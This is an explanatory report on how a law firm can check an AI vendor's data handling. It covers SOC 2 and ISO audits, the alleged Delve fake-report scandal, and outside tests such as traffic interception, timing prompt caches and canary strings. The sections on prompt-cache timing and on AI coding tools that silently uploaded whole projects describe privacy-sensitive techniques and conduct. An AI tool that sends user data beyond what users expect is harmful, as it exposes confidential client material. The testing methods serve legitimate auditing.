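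The AICPA has since proposed new criteria to fill the gap. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reported in October that the draft adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation and training data management. Of these, training data matters most to the law firm. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though vendors may adopt them earlier. A vendor whose next twelve-month period begins in January 2028 would probably deliver its first report under the new criteria in early 2029.

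Even then, a buyer could not assume that every report covered training data. The additions are points of focus, and Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls need not address each one. Under the current rules, the company and its auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion as a whole. A vendor could therefore meet a criterion on risk management without a control that keeps transcripts out of a training set.

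CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) reported in November that the AICPA also wants to revise the criteria for the description that managers write. This second proposal could matter as much to the law firm, because many of the omissions in the app vendor's report began in that description, which left out the test environment and a transcription company. A requirement to name every company that receives customers' prompts would help the law firm more than a general point about AI governance.

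The AICPA is also developing a separate certification for AI with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The two call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It is in a pilot phase, and Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. Business risk covers far more than data handling, so a law firm that receives a certificate will need to find out whether the reviewers tested data retention and training for the product it uses.

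### ISO 27001 and ISO 42001

Vendors outside the United States more often offer an ISO certificate, and many large companies have both. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes the standards but does not certify companies. Separate certification bodies issue the certificates, and national accreditation bodies supervise most of the reputable certifiers.

ISO 27001 is the standard for managing information security. Certification covers a company's management system, meaning how it identifies risks, assigns responsibility, chooses controls, checks its own work and corrects mistakes. Control Institute's *Audit Criteria* sets out the two parts of the standard that auditors work from. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements for the management system, and Annex A contains reference controls. The current edition of Annex A has 93 controls, including one on deleting information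 that a company no longer needs. The company lists the controls it has selected in a Statement of Applicability and can leave a control out if it justifies the decision.

The certification body first reviews the company's documents, then checks whether people follow them by interviewing staff and sampling records. A certificate lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit in each of the first two years. The sampling arithmetic applies here too, but the buyer usually can't do it because the auditor's report goes to the company. The buyer gets a certificate of about a page that gives the company's name, the standard, the dates and a sentence describing the scope. An exception like the engineer's 19 days of leftover access would not appear on it.

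ISO 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. A certified company has to assess how its AI systems could affect people, document the data it uses to develop them and divide responsibilities with its suppliers and customers. The standard's annex has 38 controls. ISO 42001 comes closer to the law firm's concerns, since a company that documents its training data has a record that somebody could check. But it doesn't forbid training on customers' text, so a company could openly train on every transcript it receives and still earn the certificate if it managed the process carefully.

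| | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO 27001 | ISO 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor assesses | Controls that the vendor described, over a past period | The system for managing information security | The system for managing AI |
| Who issues it | An accounting firm | A certification body | A certification body |
| What the buyer usually sees | The opinion, the description, the tests and the exceptions | A certificate | A certificate |
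| How often | Usually every year | Every three years, with yearly surveillance audits | Every three years, with yearly surveillance audits |

EY, which audits service companies, presents ISO certification as a complement to SOC reports. A SOC 2 report can include the result of a test on a particular deletion job, while an ISO certificate is better evidence that the company has a routine for noticing that the job needs someone responsible for it. If the law firm has to choose between them, it learns much more from the SOC 2 report because it can read what the auditor did.

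A buyer who is offered only a certificate can still find out more. The law firm could ask the app vendor for its Statement of Applicability to see whether it includes the deletion control. It could also ask for the findings of the latest surveillance audit, though the vendor may refuse. It should compare the scope sentence with the product, since a certificate for "software development at the Dublin office" would not cover a support team in another country that can open transcripts. The firm can also look up many certificates in IAF CertSearch, an online database run by an international association of accreditation bodies.

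### Whether audited vendors suffer fewer breaches

Buyers often treat a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate as a sign that a vendor is less likely to be hacked. Comparing the breach records of vendors with and without one would not show whether audits reduce breaches. Vendors that pay for an audit tend to be larger and to hold more data, which attracts attackers, and they may also be better at noticing breaches and more likely to disclose them. Audits could therefore reduce breaches even if audited companies reported more of them. The comparison could also make audits look more effective than they are, since companies that already take security seriously are more likely to seek one.

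A fairer study would follow the same companies before and after their first audit, alongside similar companies that had not been audited. This would be easier to do for ISO certificates, which companies publicise, than for SOC 2 reports, which they share in confidence. The study would also have to separate reports that cover the affected system from those that don't. It would answer only part of the law firm's question, because it would measure breaches, and a vendor that deliberately trains on its customers' transcripts has not had a breach.

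## Falsified and careless audit reports

A SOC 2 report is useful only if an auditor carried out the tests it lists. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused the start-up Delve of supplying hundreds of companies with reports of tests that nobody had done. Delve sells software that guides companies through the paperwork for a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate, and it pairs them with auditors. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of MIT in 2023 to build Delve, which quickly reached a valuation of $300 million.

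### How the accusation came out

In late December 2025, hundreds of Delve's clients received an email saying that their audit reports were fraudulent and that anyone could open a Delve spreadsheet with links to the confidential reports. Within days, Kaushik conceded to clients that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports, but he called the email's claims "falsified" and assured clients that their reports were valid.

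The full accusation followed on 19 March 2026 in *Delve*, a long Substack post by DeepDelver (2026). DeepDelver is the pseudonym of someone who worked for one of Delve's clients and compared experiences with users at other clients. By the author's own account, their company accepted invented evidence, gave its customers false answers about its security and kept quiet. People seldom invent admissions like that, though this one also gives the author a motive to blame Delve. The leaked files are better evidence, because DeepDelver posted them online for others to search.

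### What the leaked files contain

DeepDelver counted 575 files, of which 81 were ISO 27001 forms and 494 were SOC 2 reports. One stock sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports. Retellings such as WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* describe 493 near-identical reports, but one shared sentence doesn't establish that. The sentence also comes from the system description, which the audited company writes, so it shows only that the companies shared a template.

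The test results are harder to explain, because an auditor is supposed to design the tests and write up the results separately for each client. DeepDelver found the same tests and results in all 259 Type 2 reports, which cover a period of time. Even a company that had replaced the template with its own detailed description had the same results.

All 259 reports recorded that the auditor could not test the handling of security incidents because "there no security incidents reported", with the same word missing each time. They also recorded that the audited company had lost no customers, so the auditor could not test whether it deleted customers' data when they left. Deletion matters more to the law firm than almost any other control. If each company had a 99% chance of losing no customers during its three-month audit period, the chance that all 259 lost none would be 0.99^259, or about 7%.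 If each had a 90% chance, it would be about one in 700 billion.

Some drafts already contained the auditor's opinion and test results before the client had added a company description, a diagram or a signature. In another case, the cover named one accounting firm while the opinion carried a different firm's licence number.

DeepDelver compared drafts with finished reports that clients had published, and says the only difference was the auditor's digital signature. It made the comparison because an auditor might start from a standard form and correct it later, in which case the drafts alone would prove little.

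The claim that Delve invented evidence relies more on the author's own experience. DeepDelver describes ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and says Delve marked employees as trained and their laptops as secured when they had done nothing. Other people at Delve's clients could confirm or deny this, but an outsider can't check it from the reports alone.

### Delve's answer

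Delve disputed the accusation from the start. The business magazine *Inc.* reported that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. The company also stated "We have never signed an audit report", according to Infinity Compliance (2026), and said that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final reports. That may be true without answering the accusation, which is that Delve wrote the results and the auditors signed them.

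In a video on 3 April, the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and selected screenshots. But Kaushik conceded that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to the Mexican university UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Delve said it was removing substandard audit firms from its network and offering clients free new audits.

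| Allegation | Main evidence | Delve's position |
|---|---|---|
| Reports share one template | Text searches that anyone can repeat | Accepts that it supplies templates, as starting points |
| Delve wrote opinions and test results in advance | Unfinished drafts that already contained them | Denies it |
| Delve supplied invented evidence | DeepDelver's account and screenshots | Denies it |
| Auditors signed without testing | Finished reports that matched the drafts | Says auditors are independent, but has dropped some firms |

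Outside commentators, including the host of Complex Systems' *Delve into compliance theatre*, found the accusation credible. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, had not verified the allegations but thought them specific enough to take seriously. Both were responding to the same post, so their opinions are not independent evidence.

### Clients and lawsuits

Backers and clients began cutting ties with Delve before the allegations against it were proven. The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, and Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, confirmed the split, according to Villpress' *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* (2026). A reporter for Gazetteer SF's *Doomsday for Delve* contacted all 11 clients named in the post, but only a handful replied, and none of them defended the company. *Inc.* listed Wispr Flow, Lovable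 and 11x among the clients moving to competitors.

The lawsuit that news reports most often connect with the affair is against Mercor, which supplies data to AI companies, rather than Delve. Lisa Gill filed the class action in California on 1 April 2026, after hackers breached Mercor. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026) blames the breach on Mercor's trust in Delve, but Gill accuses Mercor of failing to maintain basic security. Proving that a worthless report caused a breach would be hard, because companies with careful auditors get hacked too.

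Regulators had shown little sign of acting by late summer. In August, Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Audit Quality Faces New Pressure As Vendor Risk Grows* (2026) still listed as an open question whether state accountancy boards would pursue cases over improper SOC 2 claims. The central allegations against Delve therefore remain unproven.

Delve's clients may be liable themselves, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). If the law firm's app vendor had used such a report in good faith, the vendor would still have told the firm something false, and the firm's contract is with the vendor.

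### Who pays the auditor

The audited company chooses and pays the auditor. It usually wants the report soon because a customer has asked for one, and it gains nothing commercially from an auditor who finds problems. The customer who relies on the report has no contract with the auditor and often doesn't read it. DeepDelver's company found that quite a few large buyers never opened its report and just ticked a box.

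Software companies like Delve also have an interest in fast audits. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published seven weeks before DeepDelver's post, described dozens of such companies, some of which refer clients to networks of small accounting firms. An auditor who depends on referrals has a reason not to upset the company that sends them. KPMG (2026) names undue influence and self-interest as the most common threats to an auditor's independence in these arrangements. KPMG competes with the cheaper firms, but steady referrals probably do influence auditors.

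Savings in money and time make careless audits tempting. DeepDelver's company negotiated Delve's price down from $15,000 to $6,000, including an ISO 27001 certificate and 200 hours of penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break into a system. The company never got the penetration test. DeepDelver estimates that Delve's process took four hours plus two hours per employee, while doing the work properly afterwards took more than 200 hours.

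Suppose the app vendor can buy a quick report for $6,000 or a careful one for $20,000, and it hopes to sell to 40 law firms at $6,000 a year each. If one firm in 20 reads closely enough to reject the quick report, the vendor loses two sales, or $12,000 in the first year, which is less than the $14,000 it saved. If one firm in ten does, the vendor loses four sales, or $24,000, and the careful report is the better choice. So the firms that read reports closely protect the firms that don't, but only if enough firms read closely.

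### TRUSTe's privacy seals

Privacy seals for websites had the same weakness two decades earlier. TRUSTe, founded in 1997, let websites that met its privacy standards display its seal for a fee. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, first circulated in 2006, compared sites with and without the seal, using ratings from a company whose software checked websites for spam and unwanted downloads. About 5.4% of the certified sites were rated untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

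Edelman argued that dubious sites are keener to apply for a seal because they gain more from it than well-known shops that customers already trust. If the certifier checks loosely, the dubious sites get through. Seals don't have to fail in this way, since sites with a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau were slightly more trustworthy than average. Most TRUSTe sites were also fine, but buyers were wrong, on average, to take the seal as a sign that a site was more trustworthy.

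In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, had skipped its promised annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. Visitors would have seen the same seal on a site whether or not TRUSTe had checked it that year. A SOC 2 report, unlike a seal, describes the tests, so a reader can question them.

### The AICPA's response

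The accounting profession had noticed the problem before Delve became notorious. In the February article, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said some high-volume firms issued reports that differed only in the client's logo. In April, Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* told auditors to examine contracts with software companies for terms that could compromise their judgment, and AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) explained how to assess such arrangements.

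In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice-president Amy Pawlicki said the biggest problem was software companies that allegedly promised clean opinions and drafted boilerplate reports, which accountants then signed without doing any work. She said licensed accountants who did this should expect peer reviewers to report deficiencies, and that anyone who signed fraudulent reports while unlicensed or outside the peer review system was breaking state law.

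Peer review is the accounting profession's own inspection system, in which one firm examines another's work. In May, the AICPA warned reviewers that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Where they see warning signs, such as implausibly short audits, they should compare several files, often about five. Comparison can expose copied reports that look normal on their own. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of scheduled reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work. A firm that fails may have to change its procedures or pay an outsider to review its finished audits, Journal of Accountancy reported.

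These measures work slowly. Firms in the programme are reviewed once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), and a high-volume firm can sign hundreds of reports in that time. The AICPA also cannot take away a licence, which is a matter for state boards. Its announcements gave no figure for how much SOC 2 work is substandard, and Pawlicki said only that most firms do the job properly, so nobody can tell whether Delve is a rare exception or an unusually visible example of a common problem.

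### Checks the law firm can make

In a few minutes, the law firm can look up the accounting firm with the state board that licenses it and search for its latest peer review in the AICPA's public file. It should also compare the licence number with the name on the cover, which would have exposed the mismatched report in the leak. The licence lookup alone would not have exposed the other reports if the firm that signed them held a valid licence.

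The law firm can also write to the auditor, using contact details from the state board's register in case those in the report are false. Auditors owe their clients confidentiality, so the app vendor will have to give permission first. Asking whether the auditor issued the report would catch a forged signature, but an auditor who signs without testing would truthfully answer yes. The firm can learn more by asking who did the testing, when, and whether the testers or the software company wrote the results.

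Comparing vendors' reports is the check most likely to have exposed Delve's. The law firm probably holds reports from its document-storage company, its payroll service and other suppliers, and software can find shared passages in seconds. The firm should focus on the auditors' tests, because their opinions follow standard wording even in honest reports. A larger collection makes a match more likely. If 2% of vendors use the same copied template, a firm with ten other reports has an 18% chance (1 − 0.98^10) of holding a match, and a firm with 50 has a 64% chance. Buyers can also search the web for matching text. DeepDelver compared 322 public security pages that Delve hosted for its clients and found that 321 listed exactly the same controls.

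A buyer with only one report can still check whether it fits the company. According to DeepDelver, the leaked reports used the same paragraphs whether a client ran on Microsoft's cloud or Google's. The app vendor's report should mention its actual product and cloud host, and something like the nightly deletion job. The parts of the report should also agree with each other. In the leaked Type 2 reports, a control on insurance against cyberattacks was paired with a test result about security incidents. Managers also claimed that the audit covered all five categories of criteria, including confidentiality and privacy, although the tests covered only security. The law firm can catch this by looking in the test results for rows on the disposal of confidential information.

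A small, careful company can pass every test in a year, so a report with no exceptions is not suspicious by itself. The law firm should look more closely at controls that the auditor "could not test" because the relevant event never happened. For example, if the auditor could not test data deletion because no customer left, the firm can ask the vendor's salesperson how many customers left that year. If any did, the firm can ask for the deletion record of a closed account.

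Requests for underlying documents worked in practice. Some of the buyers that DeepDelver's company was courting asked for its penetration test report, which didn't exist, and the company lost several deals while it tried to catch up. A questionnaire alone would not have helped these buyers, because Delve's software answered about 70% of the questions on buyers' forms using the same inaccurate policies that DeepDelver's company had adopted for the audit. The answers agreed with the audit report only because both came from the same source.

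### What a careful forgery would still pass

A more careful forger could pass all of these checks by using a licensed firm whose partner was willing to lie on the phone, writing a different text for each client and including two minor exceptions with sensible explanations. AI has made it easy to vary the text, so comparing reports will probably catch fewer fakes in future. Inventing a deletion record takes more work, but an engineer who controls the database can do it.

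An honest auditor may also reach the wrong conclusion. DeepDelver found that a reputable audit firm had written tests specific to Lovable, one of Delve's best-known clients, while the system description still contained Delve's stock sentences. DeepDelver suspects that Delve had misled the auditor with invented evidence. A call to that auditor would have reassured the buyer. Other auditors may be careless. The February article warned that rushed audits can rely too heavily on asking managers whether a control works. The results table then looks much like that of a thorough audit.

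The law firm can avoid relying on the auditor by watching the app vendor's engineer open the retention settings on a video call, but a dishonest engineer can still show the firm a system set up to deceive it.

### Whether SOC 2 reports are still worth having

Most auditors have not been accused of anything, and an auditor who signs a false report has much more to lose than a vendor who gives false answers on a form. Accountants can lose the licence they need to work, and clients or their customers may sue. Accountants can even be liable for a software company's false claims if they endorse them, according to Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group. A salesperson who wrongly ticks "yes" on a questionnaire may embarrass their employer but has no professional licence to lose. These risks deter auditors only if somebody checks their work, and an accountant who signs from abroad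 for clients they never meet may not worry much about a state board.

Audit reports are still useful evidence if a few of them are fake. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the law firm thinks there is a 20% chance that a control fails 5% of the time, and a report then shows no failures in a sample of 60. If every report were genuine, the firm should lower its estimate of that chance to about 1%. If 3% of vendors with failing controls had bought a fake report, which always comes out clean, the firm should lower its estimate to just under 2%. If 30% of them had, it should lower its estimate only to about 8%.

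The relevant figure is the share of fake audit reports among vendors whose controls fail, which could be much higher than the share among all vendors. Edelman's study gives reason to expect this gap, because companies that would fail a real audit have the most to gain from buying a fake one. The law firm should therefore check the auditor most carefully when it already has doubts about the vendor.

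## Tests a buyer can run from outside

The law firm can also gather evidence that neither the app vendor nor its auditor has prepared. It can record what the software sends from the firm's laptops, time the model's replies, demand copies of the data held about its staff, and look for traces of its text in later models. Some terms of service forbid probing or reverse engineering, so the firm should read its contract first. It should run the tests on invented meetings, because several of them send text to the company being tested.

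### Recording what the software sends

The meeting assistant encrypts its traffic, so recording it on the office network would show only which servers the assistant contacts and how much data it sends. To read the content, the firm's IT manager can install a free proxy program called mitmproxy on a test laptop and set the laptop to trust the proxy's certificate. The assistant then encrypts its messages for the proxy, which decrypts them, saves a copy and passes them on to the assistant's servers. Some apps accept only their maker's own certificate and will refuse to connect through the proxy.

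The manager then holds a fake meeting that contains a canary, a unique made-up string such as the name of a client who doesn't exist, and searches the saved traffic for it. Sorting the traffic also helps. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), a study of AI assistants built into web browsers, separated transfers to the assistant's own domain from transfers to other companies, and what the assistant sent openly from what it sent in the background.

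In 2026 Muhammad Jazlan and three colleagues at the University of California, Davis, recorded the traffic of 20 chatbots while typing the prompt "pregnancy test near me" into each. They searched the traffic for the exact words and for encoded and scrambled versions, PPC Land reports. Seventeen of the 20 chatbots shared some information with at least one outside company. Three of them (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable conversation text to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that records what visitors do on a web page so that the site's owner can replay it. Their privacy policies named some outside companies but not Clarity. A buyer who had asked the three providers for a list of recipients might well have received the same incomplete list.

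The researchers used Chrome because it blocks less tracking than some other browsers, so a firm that uses another browser might see fewer transfers. They found no conversation text or user identities going to outside companies in any chatbot's private mode. The law firm should therefore test with the browser, account type and settings that its lawyers use. IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026) describes trackers from Meta, Google, TikTok and others in the better-known assistants ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity. It reports that these trackers could expose users' data, which is a weaker finding than readable text in a recorded message.

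### Two coding tools that copied whole projects

The most detailed published recording concerns Grok Build, a coding assistant from xAI (also called SpaceXAI), the part of SpaceX that develops the Grok models. A coding assistant has to send some code to its maker, because the model runs on the maker's servers. In July 2026, *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026), by a pseudonymous researcher, showed that Grok Build sent far more than it had to.

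cereblab hid a file with a unique marker in a project and told the tool to reply "OK" without opening any files. Grok Build uploaded the entire project anyway, along with the history of past changes, through a channel separate from its messages to the model. cereblab rebuilt the project from the recorded upload and found the marker. A second, unrelated project gave the same result. In another test, on a 12 GB project full of random data, the messages to the model came to 192 KB. The separate uploads had reached 5.1 GiB, almost 28,000 times as much, when cereblab stopped recording.

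Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the uploads. That setting controlled training, so xAI could honour it and still collect the code. cereblab said that the recordings prove transmission and storage, but not that xAI trained on anything.

cereblab also had to retract an early conclusion. An initial measurement counted only the traffic of the tool's main program, found less than 1 MB, and led cereblab to believe that the large uploads were failing. In fact a separate process was sending them, and some went straight to Google's storage servers without passing through xAI's own address. An IT manager who watched only the meeting assistant's main program, or only traffic to the app vendor's domain, could make the same mistake.

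The Hacker News (2026) reports that the same version of Grok Build stopped uploading projects on 13 July because xAI had changed a setting on its servers. cereblab repeated the test six times and found no uploads. xAI then published the tool's source code. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quotes xAI's statement that it had respected users' choice to disable data upload. This is consistent with cereblab's result if xAI meant a control other than "Improve the model". xAI also pointed individual users to a privacy command, but cereblab found that the command controls how long xAI keeps data and does not limit what the tool sends.

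In cereblab's comparison, Claude Code and Codex, the equivalent tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, did not upload a copy of the project. Coding assistants therefore do not need to copy everything, and xAI chose to do so.

Two months later, the developer ferstar (2026) described a similar case in *Inside ZCode*. While freeing disk space, ferstar found a 313 MB encrypted archive of a commercial project. ZCode, a coding app from the Chinese AI company Z.ai, had made the archive, and a file beside it recorded 564 failed attempts to upload it. ferstar reverse-engineered the app and found that it encrypts each archive so that only Z.ai's server can open it.

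That kind of encryption keeps the content unreadable even after a proxy decrypts the connection, so a recording would have shown the archive's size and destination but not what was in it. ferstar learned what was inside from an unencrypted list of 42,411 files that the app had left on the disk. ferstar's archive apparently never reached Z.ai, so this evidence alone shows only an attempted upload. However, *ИИ для программистов тайно отправлял их проекты в облако* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Z.ai's server accepted a small test project after refusing a large one. Z.ai disabled the features after the reports appeared, according to *Z.ai Disables ZCode Features Over Privacy Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026).

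### What a recording leaves out

Suppose the law firm records the assistant's traffic for a day, and everything goes to the app vendor's servers as expected. The recording covers only traffic from the firm's laptop to the vendor, so it would not show the vendor's later transfers to subprocessors or any usage data the vendor sent to advertisers from its own servers. The firm can ask the vendor for a log of the outside addresses its servers contact, but it would again be relying on the vendor's own evidence.

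The result can also go out of date suddenly. xAI stopped the uploads without changing the program on users' computers, and it could restart them the same way. The Hacker News cites an analysis of a later version that found the upload code still in place but disabled by a server setting.

Some software uploads data from only a few sessions, to help engineers find faults. If the assistant did this in 2% of meetings, a test of 20 meetings would have a 33% chance (1 − 0.98^20) of catching at least one upload, and a test of 100 would have an 87% chance. The firm can easily automate the fake meetings, so it has little reason to run only a few.

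### Timing the replies

A buyer can detect a prompt cache by timing replies. If the buyer sends a long prompt twice and the second reply starts sooner, the provider probably stored data from the first request. If a different customer sends the same prompt and also gets a fast reply, the provider shares its cache between customers. One customer could then guess a prompt, send it, and tell from the speed of the reply whether another customer had recently sent it.

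*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical test for prompt caching based on response times. The researchers built prompts of 5,000 random letters, so that nobody else could have sent the same text. For each of 250 timings, they sent a prompt up to 25 times and then timed a final request that began the same way. For comparison, they timed 250 prompts that the provider had never received. They limited each answer to one token (a word or part of one), so that the timing measured how quickly the model had processed the prompt.

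They then compared the two groups. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of replies that arrive within *t* seconds. The test takes the largest gap between the groups at any point:

*D* = max over *t* of [*F*repeated(*t*) − *F*new(*t*)]

Without a cache, the two groups differ only by chance and *D* stays small. Gu and colleagues reported caching only if a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 timings in each group, the threshold is a gap of roughly 27 percentage points. If 60% of repeated prompts got a reply within 0.4 seconds and only 30% of new ones did, the gap would be 30 points and the provider would fail the test. This strict threshold makes false accusations very unlikely, but it also misses some real caches.

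"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 and detected caching at eight. Seven shared a cache between unrelated customers, namely Microsoft's Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks AI, Lepton AI, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache belonged to an embedding model, which prepares text such as transcripts for a vector store, so client text could pass through that cache. The chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared caches only within one customer's organisation, as both companies' documentation stated.

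Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out. The timings are two years old, so they are weak evidence about these companies' caches today. But the case shows that outsiders can find an undisclosed practice, for no more than about $8 a test on the chat models, and get providers to change it.

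The practical danger was limited. Gu and colleagues tried to reconstruct other customers' prompts one token at a time and failed, partly because each guess adds the guessed text to the cache and spoils the next measurement. An attacker would have a better chance with a standard form in which only a name changes, because there are fewer possibilities to try.

A timing test can miss a cache that exists. DeepSeek openly cached prompts, and its API reported how much of each prompt came from the cache, so Gu and colleagues knew that their repeated prompts were hitting it. They still found no significant difference in response times. They also detected no caching at eight other providers, some of which may have been caching without a measurable difference. The timing difference shrinks toward zero as prompts get shorter, but an hour's meeting transcript is easily long enough for the test.

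A customer could also find out how long a cache lasts by timing repeated prompts. The app vendor, which holds the account, would send several batches of random prompts at once, then repeat one batch after five minutes, another after an hour and another after a day. It would need a separate batch for each delay because repeating a prompt stores it again. If repeated prompts were still faster after a day at a provider that promised to clear its cache within minutes, the promise would be false. This test can't detect an abuse-monitoring log, because the log isn't used to answer later requests. The provider could keep every transcript for years without changing the speed of any reply.

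### Asking for the data back

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person can demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them and an explanation of why the company has it, who has received it and how long the company will keep it. The company normally has one month to answer and can take two more for complicated requests. The UK has kept the same right, and California has a similar one.

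The right belongs to individuals, not to the law firm. Because the app vendor only processes the data for the firm, it would probably refer a partner who wrote to it back to the firm. The firm can use its data processing agreement instead, because Article 28 requires the vendor to help it answer such requests. An invented client has no data protection rights, so at least one real colleague should agree to take part in the fake meetings under their own name.

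The firm should record the date, length, account and canary of each fake meeting it sends, then compare the vendor's reply with that record. If the firm held ten meetings and deleted four, a complete and honest reply would contain the other six, along with any copies of the deleted four that the vendor's retention terms allow. If the reply included a deleted meeting past its promised deletion date, the vendor would have kept it longer than it said it would. If one of the six were missing, the vendor's search would have been incomplete and might have missed other copies too.

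SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes, applied this comparison to a much larger supplier, Microsoft. It hired the consultancy Privacy Company to assess Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Privacy Company ran the product on test accounts, examined the traffic and filed access requests to see what Microsoft would disclose. In December 2024 it reported four high risks. It found that Microsoft's answers to the access requests were incomplete and hard to understand, and that Microsoft had not explained clearly enough what data it collected about people's use of Copilot. SURF advised its members not to use the product for the time being.

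Microsoft responded with fuller documentation and further commitments, and in September 2025 an updated assessment found no high risks. Two medium risks remained, one about inaccurate personal data in Copilot's answers and one about how long Microsoft kept data on Copilot use. SURF still told universities to be cautious. SURF negotiates for the Dutch higher-education sector, and a single law firm would have had much less influence. But the assessments are public, so the firm can read what Microsoft disclosed under pressure without filing a request. It should check which licence the assessors tested, because they worked on the education version.

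A reply to an access request that reports no data is better evidence than an empty account export, because a company that knowingly hides personal data risks a regulator's penalty. But staff can find only what they can search for. The model provider may store the partner's conversation in its abuse-monitoring log under the app vendor's account number, with no field for the partner's name. The GDPR also excuses a company from searching data that it cannot link to the person who asks. The provider could then truthfully reply that it found nothing about the partner while still storing the whole conversation.

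### Planting canaries for later models

The law firm can test whether a company trains on its text by planting a canary string in a transcript and checking for it in the company's next model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training on a text makes that text more probable. A model trained on the transcript should therefore assign the canary a higher probability than similar strings that nobody has sent.

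The buyer writes 1,000 strings to the same pattern, for example "The escrow reference for Orvane Tiller is" followed by eight random digits. It picks one at random, reads it out in a fake meeting and keeps the other 999 secret. When the provider releases a new model, the buyer measures the probability the model assigns to each string. If the provider never trained on the meeting, the planted string is no different from the rest and has a one-in-1,000 chance of ranking first. If *k* of the 999 secret strings rank above the planted one, the probability of it ranking at least that high by luck is (*k* + 1)/1,000, so it would rank fourth or better by luck four times in 1,000.

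These odds hold for a single test. If a firm checks ten models, the string has about a 1% chance of ranking first in at least one by luck. Each check also sends all 1,000 strings to the provider, which could store them, so the firm should plant several canaries, each with its own set of unsent strings, and use a new set each time.

Getting the probabilities is the harder problem. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) points out that many providers return little or no information about them. Without them, the firm can only give the model the start of the sentence and see whether it supplies the right digits. A model can fail that test even if it has learned a good deal from the text.

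The vendor may also change the text before training. A vendor that trains only on summaries may never use the canary reference number, and one that replaces names and numbers with placeholders would remove it while learning from the rest of the conversation. The buyer could add a less obvious canary, such as an odd but harmless phrase, though a summary might drop that too.

Even an untouched canary leaves only a faint trace in a model. A 20-token canary makes up about one part in 750 billion of a 15-trillion-token training set. Large models are usually trained on most documents only about once, and each document changes the weights very slightly. Lau and colleagues note that, for this reason, membership inference, which tests statistically whether a text was in a model's training data, performs near chance on individual documents from real training sets. Another reason is that ordinary documents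 share phrases with many others, so a model may assign a text high probability even if it wasn't trained on it. A canary made of random digits avoids this second problem, but its effect on the weights is still very small. If the planted string ranks 400th of 1,000, the buyer has learned almost nothing about whether the provider trained on it.

A model is more likely to memorize a string that appears in 50 meetings than one that appears once, unless the company removes repeated passages before training, as many do.

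### Testing whole collections of text

Lau and colleagues avoid the weakness of single texts by testing a hundred documents together. Their method doesn't need probabilities either. They prompt the model for the next token at a chosen point in a document, first with only the document's opening and then with extracts from three similar documents placed in front. The extracts usually help the model predict tokens in a document it has never seen, but they tend to make it miss some tokens it had got right in a document it has memorised. The score depends on how often the extracts help and how often they hurt.

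Only about one token position in ten changes, so testing every position would waste most of the requests. Lau and colleagues test 16 positions in each document, chosen from passages that overlap with the similar documents. At two requests per position, testing 100 documents takes 3,200 requests.

Researchers tested the method on 11 open models whose training data is public. On average, it had a 95% chance of giving a collection from the training data a higher contamination score than one from outside it, compared with 50% for random guessing. Three earlier methods that also rely only on a model's output scored between 56% and 73% on this measure. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of the unseen collections, the new method detected 89% of the ones the models had trained on.

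With those error rates, a firm that initially saw a 20% chance that a provider had trained on its transcripts should raise its estimate to about 82% after a positive result and lower it to about 3% after a negative one. If it had started at 2%, a positive result would raise the estimate only to about 27%, because most positive results would then be false. Those rates may also overstate the method's accuracy. All the unseen collections dated from after the models' training, so some of the difference may reflect newer subjects and styles instead of memorization.

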